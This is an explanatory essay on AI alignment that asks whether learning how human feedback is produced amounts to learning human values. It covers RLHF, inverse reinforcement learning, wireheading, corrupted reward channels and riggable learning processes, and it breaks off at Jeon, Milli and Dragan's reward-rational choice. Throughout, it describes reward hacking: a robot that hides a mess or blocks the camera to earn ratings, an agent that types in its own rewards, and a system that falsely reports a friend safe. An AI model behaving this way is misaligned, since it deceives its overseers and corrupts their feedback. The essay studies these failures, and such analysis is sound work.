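# Does learning how human feedback is produced amount to learning human values?

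## What does it mean to learn a feedback process?

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's reactions. A person scores an answer, picks the better of two video clips or corrects a mistake, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its later behaviour gets better reactions. The person who gives the feedback, and whose values the system should serve, is the teacher. The AI system is the learner. The learner has no direct access to the teacher's values, meaning what the teacher wants from outcomes. It gets stars, clicks and corrections, which depend on those values but also on what the teacher saw, believed and got wrong, and on how an interface turned a reaction into a number. Together, these influences make up the feedback process. With enough data, a learner could model this process very accurately, but whether it would then know what the teacher wants is disputed in AI alignment,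 the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

### Rewards, and three ways of learning them

Most formal work on the question uses the terms of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definitions. At each step the learner is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to the step. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each action. The return of a whole course of events $\tau$ is its total reward,

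$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less whenever it is below 1. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over everything that chance might do.

In RL, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers do not always keep the two meanings apart. In what follows, "values" means what the teacher wants from outcomes. Formal work represents these values as a reward or return function that exists but that the learner does not observe.

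In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer writes the reward function in advance, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people's judgments instead. An early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and said which looked more like a backflip. The algorithm found the reward function that best explained those choices, assuming that people more often pick the clip with the higher total reward. It then used RL to maximise that function and selected new pairs for the person to judge where it was most uncertain. This took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Generating text can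 also be framed as an RL problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state, the next word or word fragment as the action, and adding it to the text as the transition. The reward is then the only unknown part of the decision problem, and it has to be learned from data. Lambert writes that RLHF is now one part of how developers finish a language model, alongside training on example answers and RL on tasks where correctness can be verified, such as mathematics.

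Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the teacher is a good driver, for example, IRL tries to work out what the driver is optimising. Their main obstacle was degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any data. IRL differs from plain imitation, which copies the driver's actions without inferring their purpose. It is closely related to the reward learning in RLHF, although Lambert finds little mention of it in the RLHF literature.

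Value learning is a proposal about how to design the agent itself. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey describes agents that do not start with a fixed utility function, a function giving a number to each outcome. As LessWrong's *Value Learning* entry quotes the proposal, the designer supplies a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each one given everything the agent has observed. The agent then picks the action with the best average across the pool:

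$$\max_a \sum_U P(U\mid \text{history})\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{history}, a].$$

Dewey writes that such an agent can learn any utility function, provided that its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. This proviso matters because a designer who tells the agent that a five-star rating is evidence of a good outcome has already made an assumption about how the feedback process works. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, distinguishes ambitious value learning from much of the work on IRL, which aims to reproduce human performance and at best matches it. The goal of ambitious value learning is a utility function good enough that a system optimising it could do better by people than people do for themselves.

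### Behaviour, prediction and values

A learner can learn different things from the same feedback. It may learn only a policy that earned good ratings in training, without representing why it earned them. It may learn a model that predicts the feedback, such as how many stars the teacher will give any episode. The reward model in RLHF is of this type. Or it may learn an estimate of the values behind the feedback, which has to cover outcomes the teacher has never rated. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes this requirement explicit by defining a value as an outcome paired with the judgment a person would make on encountering it, which means that people have values about things they have never thought of.

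If the teacher sees everything that matters and rates it accurately, the predictive model and the estimate of values amount to the same thing. A small departure from these conditions can make them differ. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room while its owner is out. When it finishes, a camera takes one photograph, and the owner rates the job from that.

| What the robot does | Worth to the owner | What the photograph shows | Rating |
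|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up the mess | 10 | A tidy room | 5 stars |
| Hides the mess in a cupboard | 2 | A tidy room | 5 stars |
| Nothing | 0 | A mess | 0 stars |

Suppose the robot predicts the ratings perfectly and picks the action with the most predicted stars, minus a small penalty for battery use. If the penalty is 0.3 stars for cleaning and 0.2 for hiding, cleaning scores 4.7 and hiding scores 4.8, so the robot hides the mess and the owner gets a value of 2 instead of 10. Because both actions get five stars before the penalty, the robot would hide the mess however little battery that saved. Training on a million more photographs wouldn't change its choice, because it already predicts their ratings correctly.

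Suppose a second owner does not care where the mess goes, and values the three outcomes at 10, 10 and 0. This owner also gives 5, 5 and 0 stars, but here hiding the mess is the right thing for the robot to do. Because both owners give the same ratings, the robot cannot work out which of them it works for from star ratings alone, however many it receives.

If the robot also knows that the first owner assumes it has cleaned whenever the photograph is tidy, it can treat five stars as a judgment about cleaning, even on days when it hid the mess. It can then infer that the owner values cleaning much more than doing nothing. It has learned nothing about how the owner values hiding, because the owner has never rated a job while believing that the mess was in the cupboard. That is enough to change the robot's choice. If it puts cleaning at 10 and thinks any value from 0 to 10 is equally likely for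 hiding, hiding averages 5, and a tenth of a star in battery no longer determines which it chooses. The robot could also ask the owner. But the extra knowledge did not come from the stars. Somebody built it in, or the robot learned it from another source, and if it is wrong, the inference will be wrong too. A robot that wrongly thought the second owner made the same assumption would clean up for no reason.

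This happened in OpenAI's experiments, where a robot was supposed to grasp an object and people judged its attempts from video. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. This helped the evaluators see what the robot was doing but didn't change how the robot interpreted their feedback, so this kind of fix works only if somebody notices the trick.

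The same problem can arise without cameras. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend what it saves on the operator and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well prefer the second sequence of observations, even though hardly anyone would prefer the outcome behind it.

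Both cases assume that the teacher has definite values that the feedback fails to capture. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes that assumption. It argues that every method in use treats a rating as a measure of something stable, when the wording of a question and the design of an interface also shape the answer. In its data on judgments of harm, removing only the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for nearly one prompt in five. This is good evidence that the recorded verdicts are fragile, but weaker evidence that no stable values lie behind them, since a person can hold a firm view and still answer a badly worded question inconsistently. But when a person forms a view only in response to the question, a learner can predict the answer perfectly and still have no prior value to recover.

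### Containing values and pointing to them

A defender of prediction has a good reply to the cleaning example, which is that the robot's model of its owner was very thin and covered only photographs and stars. A better model would also predict what the owner would say on opening the cupboard, or on hearing a full account of the afternoon. Those reactions would depend on what the robot had done, so the better model would have to distinguish 10 from 2. If the model kept improving in this way until it was complete, it would have to include the owner's values somewhere, because they partly determine how the owner behaves. On this view, the gap between modelling feedback and knowing values comes from poor models and should close as models improve.

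In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accepts the premise but denies that it settles the matter. A simulation of some people that tracked every molecule would predict everything they do, and their values would be embedded in it exactly as they are in the physical people. But it couldn't serve as a machine's goal until someone specified which feature of all those molecules is the values, and nothing in the simulation labels that feature. Wentworth describes what is missing as a way to point to the values in the model.

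The difference has practical consequences for the cleaning robot. A complete model of the owner includes both the owner's annoyance at a full cupboard and the owner's habit of giving five stars to tidy photographs. To act on the model, the robot needs one of these as its target, and the stars are far easier to specify because they are a number in a log. Soares had similarly argued that a system with a refined enough model of humans may already have the data it needs, but that its designers still have to supply rules for extracting preferences from the model of the operator.

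How hard it is to point to human values inside a model depends on how the model is organised, and Wentworth is fairly optimistic about this. A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees without labelling them, yet neural networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" very simply, as the activity of one neuron or one direction in the activity of a few. He explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, meaning that it summarises the information about a patch of forest that is still relevant far away. A predictor with limited capacity benefits from using such summaries. He put the chance that human values get a similarly simple representation in systems trained for prediction at about 70 per cent. He gave only about 10 per cent for the whole route from there to an aligned system by ordinary methods, largely because any data about what people want is a proxy, and a learner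 may model the proxy instead. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and the step from trees to values is the least supported part of the argument. Wentworth himself notes that values, unlike trees, are properties of people rather than objects in their own right.

In a companion essay, *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he gives two reasons why values may be harder to locate than trees. First, people care about the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it, but they describe that world in their own concepts, some of which may match nothing. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy. A machine whose model of the world has no ghosts in it cannot check whether they are, and it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. Second, some values may not affect a person's choices. Most people want strangers they will never meet to be happy. If nothing a person does affects those strangers,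 none of that person's choices depends on the wish, and a model could predict every choice correctly while leaving the wish out. So a complete model of what goes on inside the teacher must contain the teacher's values, but a complete model of the teacher's behaviour, of which feedback is a small part, might leave some of them out.

### Three questions in one

"Does learning the feedback process amount to learning values?" therefore runs together several questions that can have different answers.

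*Are the values recoverable in principle?* This depends on what the data could support if there were no practical limits. Shah deliberately frames ambitious value learning this way, allowing infinite computing power and any kind of data, even recordings of what a person does when placed in a simulated environment with false memories. The cleaning robot cannot recover the owner's values from the stars alone, but it can partly recover them if it also knows how the owner reads photographs.

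*Will training recover them?* Even if an ideal reasoner could recover them from the data, an actual training run may not. Shah lists problems that the ideal case leaves out: the system may act on its estimate before the estimate has converged, it may meet situations unlike those it learned from, and the search for a good estimate may get stuck on a poor one. If a robot's ratings fit both "clean" and "make the photograph look tidy", it could learn either, depending on which its training made easier to find.

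Soares writes that a system intelligent enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly". He compares this to evolution. People understand that natural selection attached pleasure to sex because sex leads to offspring, but they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Similarly, a cleaning robot might have a correct estimate of 10, 2 and 0 in its model of the owner, use it to predict how the owner will react to an open cupboard, and still choose its actions based on the stars.

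## Is a reward the goal itself or evidence about the goal?

A robot that correctly estimates its owner's values but still pursues high star ratings may be working exactly as its designers intended. In standard RL, the goal is to maximise the reward, wherever it comes from. A designer can instead treat the reward as evidence about something else and make that the goal. The two designs lead to much the same behaviour as long as only good work gets good ratings, but they lead to different behaviour once the learner can affect the ratings in some other way.

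### Two designs

Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed so far, and $h'$ a complete history that continues $h$ to some final step. An agent that maximises expected reward solves

$$\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_t r_t(h'),$$

where $r_t(h')$ is the reward that arrives at step $t$. The value learner that Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* solves

$$\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h'\mid h,a)\sum_U P(U\mid h')\,U(h').$$

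The short form of Dewey's rule weighs each utility function $U$ by its current probability. The full form uses the probability that $U$ will have at the end of each possible future, which makes asking questions worthwhile. Suppose a robot has no idea whether its owner wants the window open or shut. Under the short form, both options score one half, and asking first doesn't raise the score. Under the full form, asking scores higher because the robot can hear the answer and then get the window right.

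Now suppose the cleaning robot can write to the log that stores its ratings. If it cleans, the owner gives it five stars on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, so it can expect 45 stars over ten days. If it types in five stars each day instead, it gets 50 without doing any work. The reward maximiser types them in, because its formula counts stars regardless of who produced them. Researchers call this wireheading. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes the original case, a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. He also describes a software counterpart, Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which lets an agent raise the reward it observes. Ring and Orseau showed that RL agents choose to use it.

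Give the same opportunity to a value learner that does not know whether its owner minds a hidden mess. If the robot types in the stars itself, five stars will appear whichever owner it has, so the probability of seeing them is 1 under every $U$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(U\mid \text{5 stars, typed by robot})=\frac{1\cdot P(U)}{\sum_{U'}1\cdot P(U')}=P(U).$$

The robot has learned nothing, and the room is still dirty, which is worth 0 to either owner. Cleaning is worth 10 to both, so the value learner cleans the room.

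It also has a reason to leave the log alone, because genuine ratings might have taught it something. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point in conference slides (2017), where he called the mathematical framework of RL wrong because it confuses reward signals with actual rewards. He argued that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward, and that "hijacking the mechanism loses information". He developed the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which rests on three principles. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates them: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Pressing a reward button is human behaviour, so under the third principle it is information about human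 preferences and not part of the machine's objective.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell considers a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and infers that coffee is desirable. The robot should not start wanting coffee for itself. Its objective should remain the owner's reward, while its estimate of that reward improves as it learns.

Hibbard detaches the goal from the signal in a different way. With a model-based utility function, the agent first infers a model $m$ of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the states $z$ that the environment may be in:

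$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,m)\,u(z).$$

A delusion box changes what the agent observes but not $z$, so entering the box only makes the agent less certain about $z$. Dewey's agent is uncertain about which utility function is right, whereas this agent is uncertain about the state of the world. The cleaning robot needs both kinds of uncertainty, since it may not know whether there is a mess in the cupboard or whether the owner would mind. But somebody has to define $u$ over the states of a model that the agent learned, and those states have no labels. This is Wentworth's problem of pointing to values inside a model, which is still open. *We need a field of reward function design* lists it first among possible obstacles to this kind of approach.

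All three formulas describe ideal agents that actually compute these sums. We can't determine from the formulas whether a language model trained on rewards comes to seek rewards, which is an empirical question.

### What a corrupted reward can still teach

Typing in one's own stars is an extreme case. Rewards also go wrong through faulty sensors, bugs and mistaken judges, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat all of these together. In their setup every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees

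$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may differ from state to state. In most states $C_s$ might leave the reward unchanged. In one of their examples a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that in this state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. They measure success by regret, meaning how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for its world would have collected. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds that the agent might be in.

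The paper's first result concerns an agent that cannot rule out any combination of true reward function and corruption function. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original world. The agent's regret is $M-G$ there and $G-m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$, so its regret is at least half of $M-m$ in one of the two worlds. Choosing the original world with the largest $M-m$ gives the bound.

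Avoiding the shower and baking cakes is therefore no safer for the robot than staying in it, because the shower reward may be genuine and the cake reward corrupt. Everitt and colleagues do not find this result surprising, since observed rewards have no connection with true ones if every kind of corruption is possible. The cleaning robot with two owners has the same problem on a smaller scale.

So Everitt and colleagues add assumptions that should help. Some states are known to be free of corruption, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high reward are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. In some classes of worlds that meet all these assumptions, both agents do almost as badly as possible. In the long run,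 each can lose $1-1/n$ of the available reward per step, where $n$ is the number of states not known to be free of corruption, so with ten such states the loss can be nine tenths.

Suppose the evidence-based agent visits every state and settles on a favourite. The class contains another world with the same observed rewards, in which this favourite has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest. Corrupting the rewards of those two states is enough to produce this mismatch. The agent behaves the same way in that world, so it stays in the worst state forever. More visits don't help, because it already knows what reward it will observe in every state.

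This is a worst case, and reading rewards as evidence still achieves something. No policy collects more true reward than the evidence-based agent does, averaged over the agent's own beliefs about which world it is in. The theorem refutes a stronger claim about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which a person who knows the reward function and a robot that does not both work to maximise it. Some people had argued that such a robot avoids wireheading because it uses its observations only as evidence, and *CIRL wireheading* sets out to show that it does not.

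Everitt and colleagues trace the failure to the data that standard RL provides. The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts the inflated reward of a corrupt state. Other sources can give the agent information about states it is not in, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. An expert's choice between two actions is evidence about the states they lead to, a story can describe a situation far from where it is told, and a supervisor can carefully evaluate a situation that the agent is not in. The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows that at most one of them is corrupt.

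| How the agent learns rewards | What it observes | True rewards (A, B) still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's reward only from that state | 0 in A, 1 in B | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
| Both rewards from either state | (0,1) in A, (0,1) in B | (0,1) |

In the second row, any answer other than (0,1) would require both states to be corrupt. The general theorem works the same way. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, it can learn the true reward function in finite time by trusting the safe state or taking a majority vote. Its average regret per step then falls to zero.

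The vote works because the errors depend on where the agent is when it observes a reward, not on which reward it observes. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but Everitt and colleagues say that irrational teachers and mistaken evaluations probably need other assumptions. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner rates the tidy photograph from the office, again from the train and again at home, without ever opening the cupboard. All three ratings would contain the same mistake, so a majority vote would confirm it.

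### Rewards as evidence inside a person

Philosophers have also asked what the brain's reward signals are for. *Evidentialism about Reward* (Paul de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from two demands that are hard to satisfy together. Because reward drives learning, it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, but it is also supposed to be the creature's ultimate goal. If rewards are innate signals from things such as food, sex and bodily harm, then love and science are only indirect ways of triggering those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. If rewards are instead the achievement of a person's deepest goals, it is hard to explain how the person acquired those goals, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning already requires a goal.

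In his account, the creature learns from the signal, but its target is a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this to sight, where the brain uses a pattern on the retina to estimate how far away an object is. The estimate is about the object, not the retina. In the formal version, an unknown parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The creature never observes $\theta$, but after each step it receives a signal $o$ whose probability depends on $\theta$.

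A Bayesian reasoner will converge on the true parameter $\theta^*$ if its model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx shows that something much simpler can also succeed. Temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists use to model the activity of dopamine, keeps a running estimate $V(s)$ of future reward and corrects it by the size of each surprise. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, the estimate for the sound goes up. With a separate estimate for each state, this procedure converges to the correct values provided that the signal is right on average:

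$$\mathbb{E}[o\mid s,a,s']=u_{\theta^*}(s,a,s').$$

He also says that the estimates do not converge to the true values if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. A creature with this signal will rank cake above salad, and more meals will only make it more certain of that ranking.

Calling a reward "evidence" does not by itself change what a temporal-difference learner learns. If the signal is right on average, the learner is an ordinary RL agent with a noisy reward, and reinterpreting the reward does not change what it computes. Its estimates will still be wrong if the signal is wrong on average. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its own target. That seems right for an agent that models where its signals come from. Temporal-difference learning has no such model,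 so a reward from a button raises its estimates just as a reward from cheese does.

People have some model of this kind. His example is a doughnut that somebody wants less after reading that it has 600 calories. Wentworth and his co-author Lorell give a longer example in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. Someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. They then learn that the dish is ant larvae, feel disgust and lower their estimate. When they hear that it is healthy, they raise the estimate again without any reward signal, because they already believe that health is valuable. Later they reflect that people automatically recoil from putting insects in their mouths. They would probably have felt disgust whether or not they valued the dish, so the disgust is poor evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the downgrade.

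Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new dish is equally likely to be good or bad by the person's own values, and that a bad dish causes disgust 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent. Disgust then raises the probability that the dish is bad from 50 to 90 per cent. Now add an insect reflex that causes disgust by itself 90 per cent of the time. A bad insect dish causes disgust 99 per cent of the time and a good one 91 per cent, so disgust raises the probability only to 52 per cent. A reward that the robot typed in is the limiting case, where the other cause is certain to produce the signal, so the signal provides no evidence.

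A robot can also explain away too much feedback. If it attributes every low rating to its owner's bad moods, it will discard the ratings it most needs. How much it should discount a signal depends on how likely the signal's other causes are, and the robot cannot learn that from the signal alone.

### The rule for what counts as evidence

The main objection to treating rewards as evidence starts from Dewey's condition that designers must tell the agent what counts as evidence. They do this through the term $P(U\mid h')$ in his formula, which doesn't restrict how they choose it.

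One difficulty is that a reward supports two hypotheses about the goal equally well. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that treats a large reward as a sign that something about the world is satisfactory, and has to work out what. A cleaning robot may conclude that people were satisfied by the clean room, or by the sending of the reward itself. The paper argues that no observation can refute the second hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict five stars after a good day's work, and both predict that the robot will see five stars if it tests them by typing the stars in itself. A robot that gives enough weight to the second hypothesis has a reason to take over the ratings, even though it has treated every rating as evidence.

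Designers could rule out that hypothesis by giving it a probability of zero from the start, but then the protection would come from their assumption and not from the robot's learning. An owner who shouts "I meant the room!" doesn't solve the problem either, unless the robot already has a rule for what shouting is evidence of.

The other difficulty is that the learner's own actions affect which evidence it gets. Typed stars taught the robot nothing in the earlier calculation, but that calculation assumed its rule takes account of who typed them. Suppose a designer writes a cruder rule, by which the robot concludes that the owner wants a room left alone if the log shows five stars for the untouched room. The robot can then leave the room as it is and type in five stars. It becomes certain that the owner wanted this and scores its work as perfect. The robot follows Dewey's value-learning formula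 exactly, yet it has taken control of the evidence, much as an RL agent would have taken control of the reward.

Armstrong (2015) warned in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process if it can. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* which learning processes allow this manipulation when an agent learns its reward function while acting on it. They mention an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password. The algorithm gains indirectly when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to reveal the password to the user.

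### Learners that steer what they learn

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process $\rho$ as any rule that assigns probabilities $P(R\mid h',\rho)$ to reward functions given a complete history $h'$. Each $R$ scores a whole history, so it is a return function in the sense used here. The agent maximises the expected score from whichever function it ends up with, which is the same calculation as Dewey's.

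A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, and the agent's history serves only to find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be some distribution $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h',\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h',\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the agent's prior over environments. A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift what it expects to learn. The average reward function at the end,

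$$\sum_{h'}P(h'\mid h,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h',\rho)\,R,$$

must then be the same for every policy $\pi$. If some policy changes this average, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect in advance that honest evidence will push their beliefs in a particular direction.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives 10 whatever happens and the doctor function gives 1. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say. If both would certainly give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which, then asking either parent reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable,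 because the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

Riggable processes can lead to choices that no candidate reward function supports. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point, whichever function is right.

| Whom the child asks | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function the child ends up with | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
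| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by the banker function, 10 against 9, and by the doctor function, 1 against 0. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares her 9 on the banker function with his 1 on the doctor function, although the two are on different scales. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that a learner with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove a near converse, that the reward functions in any riggable process can be relabelled, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy sacrifices reward in this way. A particular riggable learner may therefore avoid the sacrifice, but only because of which reward functions it is choosing between.

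Even when a learning process is unriggable, the learner's choices can still determine what it learns. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child cannot change the odds of either answer by choosing which parent to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career, and there is no fact for the child to discover.

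A chess example from the same paper shows how much damage this can do. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it.

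Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes and puts in an envelope. If somebody wrote it an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it, but if somebody is due to write it an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody would have written an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot influence it, because forging a message reveals nothing about what the message would have been. In general, the designer fixes a default policy, and the agent tries to work out what the original learning process would have concluded under that policy.

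They tested this in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Before asking either parent, the agent considers the two careers equally likely. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual learner treats whatever she would say as correct. The scores below also use her answer as the standard.

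| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Its score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but its rule credits the answer only if it has asked her. The second row is more worrying. The agent avoids both parents because it can predict that either would say "doctor", and it values a 50% chance that the money is worth 10 at 4.9. The scores in the last row depend on counting the mother as right. If the experimenters had chosen the father as the default, the standard learner would have matched the counterfactual one. So the experiment shows what happens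 when a learner departs from a standard that somebody has already picked, but not how to pick that standard.

Uninfluenceable learning also has the practical drawback that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues expect that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner can influence the changes they make.

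The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the learner draws the right conclusion. A cleaning robot could aim for the ratings its owner would have given the day's photographs if the robot could not access the log or affect the owner's mood. Forging stars or flattering the owner would not change those hypothetical ratings, so the robot would gain nothing by it. But the owner would still have given five stars to a photograph of a tidy room, even if the robot had put the mess in the cupboard instead of the bin.

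## How can values be recovered from feedback when the learner's model of the teacher is right?

The owner who rated photographs could not see inside the cupboard, and more ratings could not make up for that. Suppose instead that the owner sees everything the robot does, and that the robot knows exactly how the owner's values lead to choices. The robot's assumption about that link is its teacher model. If the model is right, the robot can infer the owner's values from the owner's choices, though how much it can infer depends on the kind of choices it sees.

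### Reasoning from behaviour to reward

Because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a probability to every candidate instead of looking for a single answer. For this they need a teacher model that turns a reward function into predictions. In theirs, an expert in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

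$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp(\alpha\,Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\alpha\,Q^*_R(s,a'))},$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and $\alpha$ is larger for a more reliable expert. Such an expert usually takes the better action but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. Researchers call this behaviour noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Bayes' rule then turns the model round. After the learner has seen actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

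$$P(R\mid \text{actions})\propto P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid s_i,R).$$

Suppose the robot watches its owner tidy up. The owner can carry the mess to the bin or push it into the cupboard, which is less work. The robot initially thinks the owner is as likely to mind hidden messes as not. If the owner minds, the bin is better by 2 points, and if not, the cupboard is better by 1. With $\alpha=1$, an owner who minds uses the bin 88 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't uses it 27 per cent of the time. One trip to the bin raises the probability that the owner minds from 50 to 77 per cent, and three trips raise it to 97. If the owner then shoves something into the cupboard, the probability drops only to 85 per cent, because the robot's model allows for slips.

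Once the robot has a probability for every reward function, it still has to choose how to act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the average reward function. This works because the expected return of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging before or after summing gives the same answer. The result applies to a policy chosen once, on the evidence so far. A robot that can still ask questions has a reason to do so, as in the full form of Dewey's rule.

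When several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well, the choice between them depends on the starting probabilities $P(R)$. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, the expert keeps taking an action that leads to three different states with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and might be after any of them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, had broken such ties by picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir show that, for a fully known optimal policy, this is the same as choosing the most probable reward function when the starting probabilities favour rewards near zero in most states. Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule therefore amounts to an assumption about what the teacher is likely to want.

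### Feedback as a choice

People do much more than demonstrate. They compare, correct, scold, give instructions and reach for the off switch, and it would be awkward to need a separate theory for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one recipe for all of these. The learner asks which options $\mathcal C$ the person was choosing from, and what robot behaviour $\psi(c)$ each option $c$ stands for. It then assumes a noisily rational choice among those behaviours:

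$$P(c\mid G,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,G(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp(\beta\,G(\psi(c')))}.$$

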